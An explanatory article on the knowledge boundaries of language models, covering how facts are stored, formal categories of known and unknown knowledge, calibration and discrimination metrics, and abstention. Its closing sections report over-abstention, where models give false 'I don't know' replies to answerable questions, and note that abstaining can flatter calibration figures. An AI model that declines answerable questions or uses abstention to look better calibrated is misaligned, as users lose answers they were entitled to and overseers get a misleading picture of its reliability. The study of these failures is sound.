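# Knowledge boundaries of language models and why trustworthy deployment depends on them

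## What a knowledge boundary is

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of text which pieces tend to follow which. Its answers to factual questions are sometimes false, and the false answers usually read as well as the correct ones. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. Boundary awareness is how well the model can tell which side of that line a question falls on.

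Interest in the knowledge boundary comes largely from people who want to use models in practice. A hospital or a law office can tolerate a source with gaps if someone can tell where the gaps are. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024), a survey of the field, calls understanding the boundary crucial for trustworthy deployment. That claim assumes the boundary can be found, so this section begins with how models acquire facts.

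### How a model holds facts

A model's parameters are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. No part of the model is a table of facts. Text enters the model as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

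On the common account, a language model stores facts mainly in its MLPs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose one unit is active whenever the text concerns the bridge, and another unit represents "in San Francisco". If training has made the weight between them large, the first unit activates the second, and the model will probably go on to place the bridge in the right city. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Michael Jordan, and adds that the links can connect directions in activation space as well as single units. On this account, a fact is a connection strength, which can vary by degree.

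Researchers still disagree about where and how models store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced recall through several families of models and located facts in the early MLP layers of GPT-type models, but more in the attention parts of the Qwen models. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer toy model, far simpler than a commercial one, to memorise random pairings of subjects and attributes. The subjects' own vectors carried the attributes, and the MLP only selected the one that the question asked for. With the MLP frozen and suitable new subject vectors added, the model could handle pairings it had not been trained on. The disagreement matters less here because neither account provides a way to look up what a model holds, so people mostly have to find out by asking it questions.

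Training also limits how recent a model's knowledge can be. The training text ends at some date, called the training cutoff, and the parameters cannot record events after it. A search tool can supply later facts, but these come from the pages it retrieves, not from the parameters. The cutoff is also an imprecise guide to how recent a model's knowledge is. LLaMA2, a 2023 model from Meta, had training text reaching into 2022, but according to work that Li and colleagues cite, it tends to draw on data from earlier years, such as 2019.

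Why does a model answer when it does not hold the fact? At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the steps:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer, and the bar means "given". This procedure has no built-in "no entry found" result. If the relevant connection is weak or absent, the probabilities at each step still add up to one, and they are spread over tokens that fit the context, such as a name of the right nationality or a year in the right decade. "I don't know" is another possible string of tokens, and training determines how probable it is.

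In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012.

### Three boundaries and four types of knowledge

Li and colleagues start from K, the set of all knowledge known to humans. Many questions can be about the same fact, so they represent a piece of knowledge *k* by a set Qₖ of pairs (q, a), each a question and its correct answer. Nobody can test every phrasing, so they use Q̂ₖ for the subset of pairs available to a tester. θ is the model's parameters, P(a | q; θ) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer *a* when asked *q*, and ε is a cut-off between 0 and 1.

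The boundaries nest inside one another. Within the outward boundary lies whatever the model gets right on all the phrasings in Q̂ₖ. The parametric boundary is wider and takes in any fact that at least one phrasing in Qₖ can bring out. The universal boundary encloses everything humans know and can express as questions and answers. Four types of knowledge follow. (The sign ∈ means "is a member of", and ∅ is the empty set.)

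*Prompt-agnostic known knowledge* comes out on every phrasing tried:

PAK = { k ∈ K : P(a | q; θ) > ε for every (q, a) ∈ Q̂ₖ }

*Prompt-sensitive known knowledge* comes out on some phrasing, though at least one of those tried fails:

PSK = { k ∈ K : P(a | q; θ) > ε for some (q, a) ∈ Qₖ, and P(a | q; θ) < ε for some (q, a) ∈ Q̂ₖ }

*Model-specific unknown knowledge* is something people know but no phrasing can get out of this model:

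MSU = { k ∈ K : P(a | q; θ) < ε for every (q, a) ∈ Qₖ }

*Model-agnostic unknown knowledge* is unknown to people too, so that it has no question-and-answer pairs:

MAU = { k ∈ K : Qₖ = ∅ }

An example makes the sorting concrete. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer with these made-up probabilities:

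| Phrasing | Correct answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At which club did Oasis play their first gig? | the Boardwalk | 0.81 |
| Where was the first Oasis concert? | the Boardwalk | 0.64 |
| Complete the sentence: Oasis made their debut at the … | the Boardwalk | 0.90 |
| Which band made its debut at the Boardwalk? | Oasis | 0.22 |

A fact's category can change with ε and the phrasings tested, even though the model stays the same. At ε = 0.5, the fact is prompt-sensitive because the last of the four phrasings fails, but a tester who stops after the first three would classify it as prompt-agnostic. At ε = 0.2, it is prompt-agnostic on all four phrasings. At ε = 0.95, it is unknown to the model if these four phrasings are all of Qₖ.

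### Where the definitions give trouble

Testing can support the label "model-specific unknown" but never fully establish it, because a model that has failed on every phrasing so far might succeed on the next. A single correct answer is enough to show that the model holds the fact, unless it was lucky. However, the definition doesn't exclude phrasings that give the answer away, and if those count, a model that merely repeats what it reads holds every fact. Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem by using only passages that don't contain the answer as prompts.

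In practice, wording may matter less than the definitions suggest. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with natural rewordings across 13 models and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. The direction of the question did matter. OpenAI's GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it held when the question followed the source's order, and 74% when it reversed that order (last row of the table). The wording tests compare whole distributions, though, so a model could still recall a fact under one wording and miss it under another without changing the distribution.

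The cut-off is a choice too. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the gradable answers among eight samples to be correct, and report that their findings survive other settings. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, soften the line instead. Their quantity is entropy, E = −Σ P(w) log P(w), which is low when the model's probability sits on a few words and high when it is spread over many. The chance that a question lies within the boundary is then

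P(within | E) = σ(β(E₀ − E))

where E₀ is the entropy cut-off, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how abruptly the chance falls as E passes E₀. A gradual line suits gradual connection strengths. But entropy measures how concentrated the model's answers are, whatever the truth may be, and a model that puts 0.761 on "BMW" is fairly concentrated on a mistake.

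Then there is luck. Asked for the native language of an obscure person with a French name, a model that favours French will often be right without holding any fact about that person. Philosophers have spent a long time on this. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five of their definitions to language models:

- For Crispin Sartwell knowledge is true belief, where a belief has to cohere with everything that follows from it. A guess stands alone, so it does not count.
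- Robert Nozick, in their reading, asks for a justification as well, which a guess lacks.
- Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and declines to break it into parts. The version for models is that a model knows whatever its store of knowledge includes.
- Linda Zagzebski requires that the belief arise from an aim at the truth.
- For J. L. Austin, knowledge has to support further correct and relevant predictions.

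The formulas above do not test for any of this. A model could pass by assigning high probability to Lionel Messi playing for Inter Miami, even if it failed to say that he lives in Miami. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two professions prefer different definitions of knowledge, so agreement is not close. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a kind of "animal knowledge" to models, meaning that they can be reliable without access to the reasons why. Li and colleagues concede that they offer no formal definition of knowledge. Experimenters mostly limit the role of luck by choosing questions that are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, asked about relations such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label.

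The fourth type more obviously contradicts itself, because its members come from K, the things humans know, but its description calls them unknown to humans. Read strictly, the set is either empty or holds only what people know but cannot put into a question and answer. Under the same formula, an item with an empty Qₖ also qualifies as prompt-agnostic *known* knowledge, because Q̂ₖ is then empty too, and a condition on every member of an empty set holds automatically. An easy fix is to draw the fourth type from all the questions anyone could ask and limit it to those whose answers lie outside K. That still leaves no place for something a model knows and no human does, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise among the limitations of their scheme.

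The fourth type also includes ambiguous and controversial questions, but they fit it badly. "When did the war end?" has an answer once the asker says which war, and a controversial question has several answers that informed people defend. Neither involves the kind of ignorance that everyone shares about life on other planets. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas et al., 2023) adds questions with a false premise, where the useful reply is a correction. A single label for all of these doesn't much help a designer who wants the model to ask for clarification, lay out the positions or correct the asker, depending on the question.

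Of the three boundaries, the outward one comes through these objections best, provided that whoever reports it also states the phrasings and the cut-off.

### The boundary and awareness of it

An older scheme keeps the two notions apart. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) draws a grid with the contents of the model's memory on one axis and the model's grasp of those contents on the other. Known knowns are facts the model holds and can use. Unknown knowns are facts it holds but fails to use. Known unknowns are questions it can't answer, and its replies show this. Unknown unknowns are questions it can't answer but treats as if it could. In the simplest case, hallucinations come from these unknown unknowns.

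Yin and colleagues tested whether models recognize questions they can't answer. They collected 1,032 questions without a definite answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. They scored models on how well their expressions of doubt identified the unanswerable questions. GPT-4, then the strongest model, scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

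Those numbers are now out of date, and even then the test was a poor measure of a model's own boundary. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly. By that count, more than half of them lay outside its boundary, but the scoring counted doubt about any of them as an error. The test measured whether a model can recognise questions that nobody can answer.

Li and colleagues make a similar mistake when they map their types onto the grid. They classify both kinds of unknown knowledge as known unknowns and leave unknown unknowns undefined, but their formulas describe only whether the model has the answer, not whether it can detect that it lacks one. For two models with the same boundary, a model-specific unknown may be a known unknown for the one that abstains (declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge) and an unknown unknown for the one that makes something up.

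### Facts that a model encodes but does not produce

Unknown knowns turn out to be common. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, measures them using a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a model's outputs and its internal states. For each question, a method scores a set of correct and incorrect answers. The model's knowledge of that question is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of the word "True" when the model is prompted to judge a proposed answer. The internal method uses a probe, a linear classifier that reads the network's intermediate states and was trained on other facts. Knowledge is hidden when the internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

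The experiment covered about 1,700 questions, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by a relative average of 40%, though the gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. On the Volvo question, the output probabilities ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly and the probe ranked all 8 correctly. The correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. In 7.2% of the questions, as in this one, the probe ranked every pair correctly even though no sample was correct and the right answer had a probability under 0.01.

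A perfect ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of just 0.465 when ranking it first, and somebody had to supply that answer before the probe could rank it. The models were also small. Calderon and colleagues studied much larger ones through their outputs, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it can complete the original passage when the text is cut off just before the answer, and *knows* the fact if it can answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from little-read ones, but its direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% for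 popular pages to 63.3% for little-read ones.

Completing a passage of about 100 words is an easy test of whether a model holds a fact, because that much context may allow some inference, and Wikipedia is an easy source for any model. The 95–98% figures should not carry over to company records or specialist medicine. The gap between holding and recalling facts is harder to dismiss, because the researchers screened out guessable answers and measured both on the same facts.

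Reasoning helps models recall facts that they encode but do not directly know. Calderon and colleagues found that letting thinking-optimised models write out intermediate text before answering recovered 40–65% of these facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps even with questions that need no chain of deduction, such as one about a band's first gig. In one test they replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Gemini 2.5 Flash still improved, from 20.6% to 26.2% correct on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. The rest comes from the content of the reasoning, because related facts prime the answer. When those facts are hallucinated, the final answer is more likely to be false. *Improving Parametric Knowledge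 Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not by default reason in the way that best helps recall, and that further training can improve this.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, and replication elsewhere would strengthen it. If it holds, a model's outward boundary depends on the mode it runs in and how much thinking it is allowed, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is absent from the model.

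### Knowing without being in a position to know it

Philosophers have long discussed the gap between knowing something and knowing that you know it. Under the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows, or is at least in a position to know, that they know it. If the principle held for models, any model inside its knowledge boundary could in principle tell that it was. Williamson argues that the principle fails even for people.

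A familiar example is the unconfident examinee, who answers questions on English history correctly because of lessons long forgotten, but thinks they are guessing. Williamson (2013) writes in *Very Improbable Knowing* that describing the examinee as someone who knows "may well be right", but an opponent can simply deny it. The main argument does not rely on such verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* sets out its steps. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. They pay close attention all morning but cannot notice any change within a millisecond.

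1. Assume that whenever this person feels cold, they know it.
2. Knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. So if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold a millisecond later, since they cannot tell the two moments apart.
3. By the assumption, they know it at that later moment too, and so they feel cold at the next one, and so on until noon.
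4. At noon they feel hot. The assumption must be false, and at some moment the person feels cold without being in a position to know it.

Knowing something is also a condition that people gain and lose gradually, so the same reasoning applies to it, and the KK principle goes.

Williamson also gives a small model with three positions in a row, x, y and z, and a person who can never rule out a position next to their own. Let *p* be the statement "I am at x or y". At x the person knows *p*, because x and y are the only positions they cannot rule out. At y they do not know *p*, because they might be at z. So at x they know *p* but cannot rule out being at y, where they would not know it. If the positions are equally likely to begin with, the probability that they know *p*, given their evidence at x, is one half. Williamson brings that probability arbitrarily close to zero by adding copies of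 y.

Critics have mostly attacked step 2. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that the argument works only if beliefs about a condition can fail to match it even under ideal reflection. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends Williamson but holds that the step needs an empirical assumption about the believer, roughly that belief does not stop at exactly the instant the feeling does, or would not in some very similar case. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, allows that the argument may succeed against knowledge but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief.

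The argument about the person on the cold morning can be adapted to a model. Suppose we order questions from those the model almost always answers correctly to those it almost never does, with tiny differences between neighbours, and draw the boundary where the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. Suppose also that the model gives some signal that a question is inside the boundary, but the signal cannot separate neighbouring questions. If the signal extends right up to the boundary, it will sometimes appear beyond it. To be reliable wherever it appears, it has to stop short, so there will be questions just inside the boundary that the model usually gets right without any reliable sign that it will. This conclusion depends on Srinivasan's empirical assumption that signals are this coarse, and an argument about people cannot establish whether that assumption holds for models.

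The boundary in the formulas is also sharp partly because the tester has the correct answer *a*, which is needed to compute P(a | q; θ), while a model in use does not. The model may still be good at recognizing what it knows and doesn't know far from the boundary. But to get dependable answers near it, a designer has to let the model answer only questions that fall somewhat inside the boundary, which means losing some answers that would have been correct.

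## Calibration, discrimination and abstention

A model's confidence is a number or phrase that stands for how likely its answer is to be correct. A designer who wants a model to answer only questions well inside its knowledge boundary needs this confidence to be high there and to fall towards the edge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe three sources of it: the probabilities the network gives the answer's tokens, an explicit statement such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer.

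These signals can disagree within one model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root for an answer of *T* tokens, which gives 0.9 again. Most users never see these probabilities and can judge a model's confidence only from its wording, so a claim that a model is well calibrated means little unless readers know which signal was measured.

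Testing a confidence signal requires the model's confidence on each question and a judgment of whether its answer was correct. Correctness is hard to define for essays, but most short-answer benchmarks already supply that judgment. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models.

An invented example shows what each measure detects. Three models give the same answers to the same 1,000 questions and get 700 right, so they differ only in their confidence.

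| | 600 questions, 570 answered correctly | 400 questions, 130 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 95% | 32.5% |
| Model C | 99% | 90% |

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of answers that are correct at that confidence:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p that the model uses

Model A passes, since it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and 70% of its answers are correct. Model B passes too, because its confidence in each group matches the share of correct answers, which is 95% (570 of 600) in one and 32.5% (130 of 400) in the other. Model C fails in both groups, and badly in the group of 400.

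The usual measure of the failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's size |Bₘ|:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For Model C this is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.254. Its confidence is about 25 points too high on average. Models A and B score zero.

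The tester chooses the bins, and that choice can hide large calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence to 500 questions and gets 99% of them right, then gives 99% to another 500 and gets 91% right. With ten equal bins, both groups land in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the measured error is zero. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.08. Two versions of the formula are also in use. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses the midpoint of each bin instead of the average confidence inside it. Under that version, a perfectly calibrated Model A gets an error of 0.05, because its 70% confidence falls in the bin from 70% to 80%, whose midpoint is 75%.

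The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A model can bring its calibration error close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as Model A does. The Brier score, for which lower is better, gets worse when a model discards information this way. It rises from 0.116 with Model B's confidences to 0.210 with Model A's.

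But one number now covers two different faults. If we group the answers by confidence, with nᵍ answers in group g, confidence cᵍ and accuracy aᵍ, the score splits into two sums:

Brier = Σ (nᵍ/N)(cᵍ − aᵍ)² + Σ (nᵍ/N) aᵍ(1 − aᵍ)

The first sum comes from miscalibration. The second would remain even if every confidence matched its group's accuracy. Model C's score of 0.249 is 0.133 from the first sum plus 0.116 from the second, while Model A's 0.210 comes entirely from the second. Ranking the models by Brier score alone would put A ahead of C, although C's confidence is far more informative about which answers are wrong.

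### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) calls it failure prediction and reports it beside calibration, because a model can be calibrated on average and still fail to tell its successes from its failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the quantity as a bet. Take one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you win, with a tie counting as half a win:

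AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the confidence of a random correct answer and s⁻ is that of a random wrong one. With 700 correct and 300 wrong answers, there are 210,000 pairs. Under Model A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Under Model B the correct answer has the higher confidence in 153,900 pairs and the lower one in 3,900, and the other 52,200 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (153,900 + 26,100) / 210,000, or about 0.86. Model C puts the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is identical.

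A designer who plans to hold back doubtful answers will care more about two other quantities. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers and does not abstain on, and selective risk is the error rate among those it does answer. With R right answers, W wrong ones and N questions:

Coverage = (R + W) / N  Selective risk = W / (R + W)

The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. Start with the most confident answer, add the rest in order of falling confidence, and note the error rate at each step. For Models B and C, the risk stays near 5% until coverage reaches 60%, then climbs to 30% as the other 400 answers come in. Model A offers no order to follow, so its risk is about 30% at any coverage. Averaging the risk over all the steps gives the area under the curve, AURC:

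AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (1 − (number correct among the k most confident answers) / k)

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.254 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.116 | 0.249 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AURC (ties in random order) | 0.300 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Error rate at 60% coverage | 30% | 5% | 5% |

AURC also depends on how many answers are wrong. Even if these 1,000 answers were sorted perfectly, AURC would be about 0.05, so it is a poor way to compare models of different accuracy.

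### Acting on confidence, and repairing it

A user might act on an answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being correct. With Model B, the user acts on 600 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and looks up the rest. With Model C, a user who trusts the stated confidence acts on all 1,000 answers and gets 300 wrong. With Model A, the user acts on none. If the threshold drops to 60%, the user acts on all of Model A's answers, including the wrong ones. Because Model A gives every answer 70% confidence, that figure can help someone decide whether to use the model at all, but not which of its answers to trust.

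Only B is usable as it stands, but C is one step away. Someone checks a sample of C's answers, finds that "99%" means about 95% and "90%" means about a third, and changes the labels. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, do this with logistic calibration. They take a raw score z and fit two numbers, α and β, on 500 labelled examples:

p̂ = σ(αz + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

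If z is the log-odds of Model C's stated confidence, α = 1.53 and β = −4.10 convert Model C's confidences into Model B's. A sample of 500 answers would include about 200 from the weaker group, enough to estimate that group's 32.5% accuracy to within about three percentage points most of the time.

Such a fit doesn't help Model A. Its input is always 70%, so the output is also a single number, and the labelled examples only confirm that 70% was right. A rescaling that keeps the answers in order changes calibration but leaves AUROC the same. For example, in the research assistant described in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic regression, which also preserves order, cut calibration error from 0.325 to 0.164, while AURC moved only from 0.079 to 0.076. The paper also credits the method with better discrimination,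 but isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores, not swap them, so the small drop in AURC more likely comes from a change in ties.

Improving Model A requires a new signal. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector that reads the question and the proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. Compared with a rescaled version of the model's own confidence, the selector raised coverage on one set of trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, without refitting, the selector still did worse than a system that never answers. Labelled examples improve confidence estimates for similar questions, but a designer has to check how far the improvement extends.

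Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because the confidence numbers may be meaningless even when AUROC is high. That's true for a user who has only the numbers, but a designer who can label a few hundred answers should prefer Model C to Model A.

### Text probabilities are not confidence in an answer

Some of the literature uses "calibrated" in another sense. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) define it for a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text. Such a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a share z of naturally occurring text. This definition compares the model's probabilities with what people write, regardless of whether a particular statement is true. Readers who confuse the two senses may mistake the paper's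 title for a warning against calibration in the other sense.

Suppose a model's training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. Giving each date a probability of about 1/365 is sensible text prediction. But a model that picks a date from that distribution and prints it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Now suppose further training makes it reply "I don't know". Those words rarely follow such a question in ordinary text, so its text calibration gets worse while its answers get better. This is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that aligned models, those trained further to be helpful and truthful, "should be poorly calibrated". They mean their own, quite weak, measure:

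δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above a single cut-off. The model generates a text from T with frequency p̂(T), and such texts occur in the training distribution with frequency p(T). A model that has learned nothing about language and gives every text the same probability gets a perfect δ of zero. This is not an argument against calibrated confidence in answers, because a model can abstain on every birthday it hasn't learned and give accurate confidence for the others.

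The two senses differ even when all the relevant facts are known. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that predicts text will give "heads" a probability that reflects how people write about coins, which may be higher than 60%. A model trained to be right as often as possible should answer "heads" every time, so the probability of that token should approach 1. A model asked for the chance of heads should write "60%", and only this last figure is about the coin. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the sound way to get a probability about the world is to have the model state one. They also find that many papers treat token probabilities as if they were such statements. Their argument settles what a stated figure means, but the figure can still be wrong.

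Text probabilities sometimes work as a measure of confidence. A model can give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in that answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. This share agreed well with accuracy for models that had only been pretrained and that answered in a word or a sentence.

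The proposed explanation is that a model which is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer. Training should therefore remove the gap between confidence and accuracy, as long as the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. One step in this argument has been proved, and the others have been proved only in weaker forms. Confidence stopped matching accuracy after reinforcement learning and when models reasoned step by step, conditions that cover most of the models people use. The match also depends on test sets in which the text after a question is nearly always the correct answer, which is often not the case on the open web.

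### Replies that are not plain answers

A confidence score is useful in practice when a low score changes what the system does, most obviously by making it abstain. Answering is worth more than abstaining above some probability of being correct, and that threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are. Several other kinds of reply look like abstention but have different causes. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses a question that can produce all of them, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

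| Kind of reply | Example | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | I don't know. | The model lacks the answer |
| Policy refusal | I can only help with homework. | A rule forbids answering |
| Partial answer | In the 2016 film it was Scarlett Johansson. I don't know about the 1967 one. | The model has some of what the user asked for |
| Hedged answer | It was probably Scarlett Johansson. | The model answers with lowered confidence |
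| Request for clarification | Which film do you mean? | The question has several readings |

A policy refusal gives no information about a model's knowledge boundary, since a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may know how. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) therefore recommends counting policy refusals in safety tests and excluding them from knowledge tests. Refusals can be sorted by type when the reply gives a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides them into those that cite a lack of capacity, a policy or an ethical objection, and those that cite nothing. Two people who sorted 100 replies this way agreed on every one. Abstentions are only part of the capacity group, which also includes replies that cite missing tools or, for example, a lack of feelings. The stated reason may also not be the real one. Some replies announce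 a refusal and then do the task anyway, so Li, Wang and colleagues judge compliance by what the reply contains.

Hedged answers are harder to score. The grading rules in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) count "Most likely red" as an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, lets its grader count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. A reply of "I'm not sure, but most likely red" could be counted as either, and a model that hedges a lot will have very different abstention rates on the two tests. *It Depends* (2025) puts hedges in a separate category, which seems right. A hedged answer can still be correct or wrong, so it belongs in the calibration figures at whatever confidence its wording suggests.

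Whether a model should ask for clarification also depends on its knowledge boundary. Tang and colleagues separate the answers a question allows from those a given model can produce. To find out what a model can produce, they ask it for possible answers, have it write a more specific question for each one, and keep the answers it reliably repeats when asked that question. A model that can supply both actors should ask which film the user means, and one that knows neither should abstain. Tang and colleagues hold that a model that knows only the 2016 cast has no alternative reading it can act on. That goes a little too far, because a model can know that an older film exists without knowing who was in it, and the partial answer in the table would then serve the user better than a name alone.

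Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from an ambiguous question and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention for aleatoric uncertainty and a search or further training for epistemic uncertainty. But when a question is ambiguous, asking the user what they meant is usually better than abstaining.

### Too much doubt

A model that abstains on everything makes no mistakes, so any test of abstention needs two rates. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets y(q) to 1 if the model abstains on question q and to 0 if it doesn't. With D⁺ for the questions that call for abstention and D⁻ for the answerable ones:

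Abstention rate = Σ y(q) / |D⁺|, over all q in D⁺

Over-abstention rate = Σ y(q) / |D⁻|, over all q in D⁻

A model that always abstains scores 100% on both rates. The second rate has the same weakness as Yin and colleagues' test of doubt, in that it can count an honest "I don't know" as a fault.

Blanket hedging fails in a different way. If every reply carries the same warning that it may contain mistakes, the warning does not distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. This is more precisely a failure of discrimination, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class it as a calibration failure. A model that attached "about 70% likely" to every reply and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would not know which replies to check.

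A false "I don't know" is the opposite mistake to a hallucination, because the model treats a question inside its knowledge boundary as if it were outside. Suppose a model with Model B's answers abstains on 400 questions. If it abstains on the 400 with low confidence, it loses 130 correct answers and avoids 270 wrong ones. If it picks 400 at random, it loses about 280 correct answers and avoids only 120 wrong ones, although the abstention rate is still 40%. Abstaining can also make a model's confidence look better than it is. If Model C declines the 400 questions to which it gave 90% confidence, its calibration error on the rest is 0.04, down from 0.254, even though its confidence in each answer hasn't changed. Ravikumar therefore asks that any comparison of models' calibration also report their coverage.

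*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Some of those abstentions may be justified, since a model may have little knowledge of the Arctic. But three models from one company spanned the entire range, which suggests that a model's tendency to abstain depends heavily on its training and not just on its knowledge.

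One way to tell false abstentions from genuine ones is to test the model on the same questions when it has to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compares models with and without an "Unknown" option. On a set of true-or-false logic problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 76.5% right without the option. With it, the model abstained on 38.6% of the problems and got 54.1% right. The paper attributes the drop to the presence of an extra option, regardless of what that option means.

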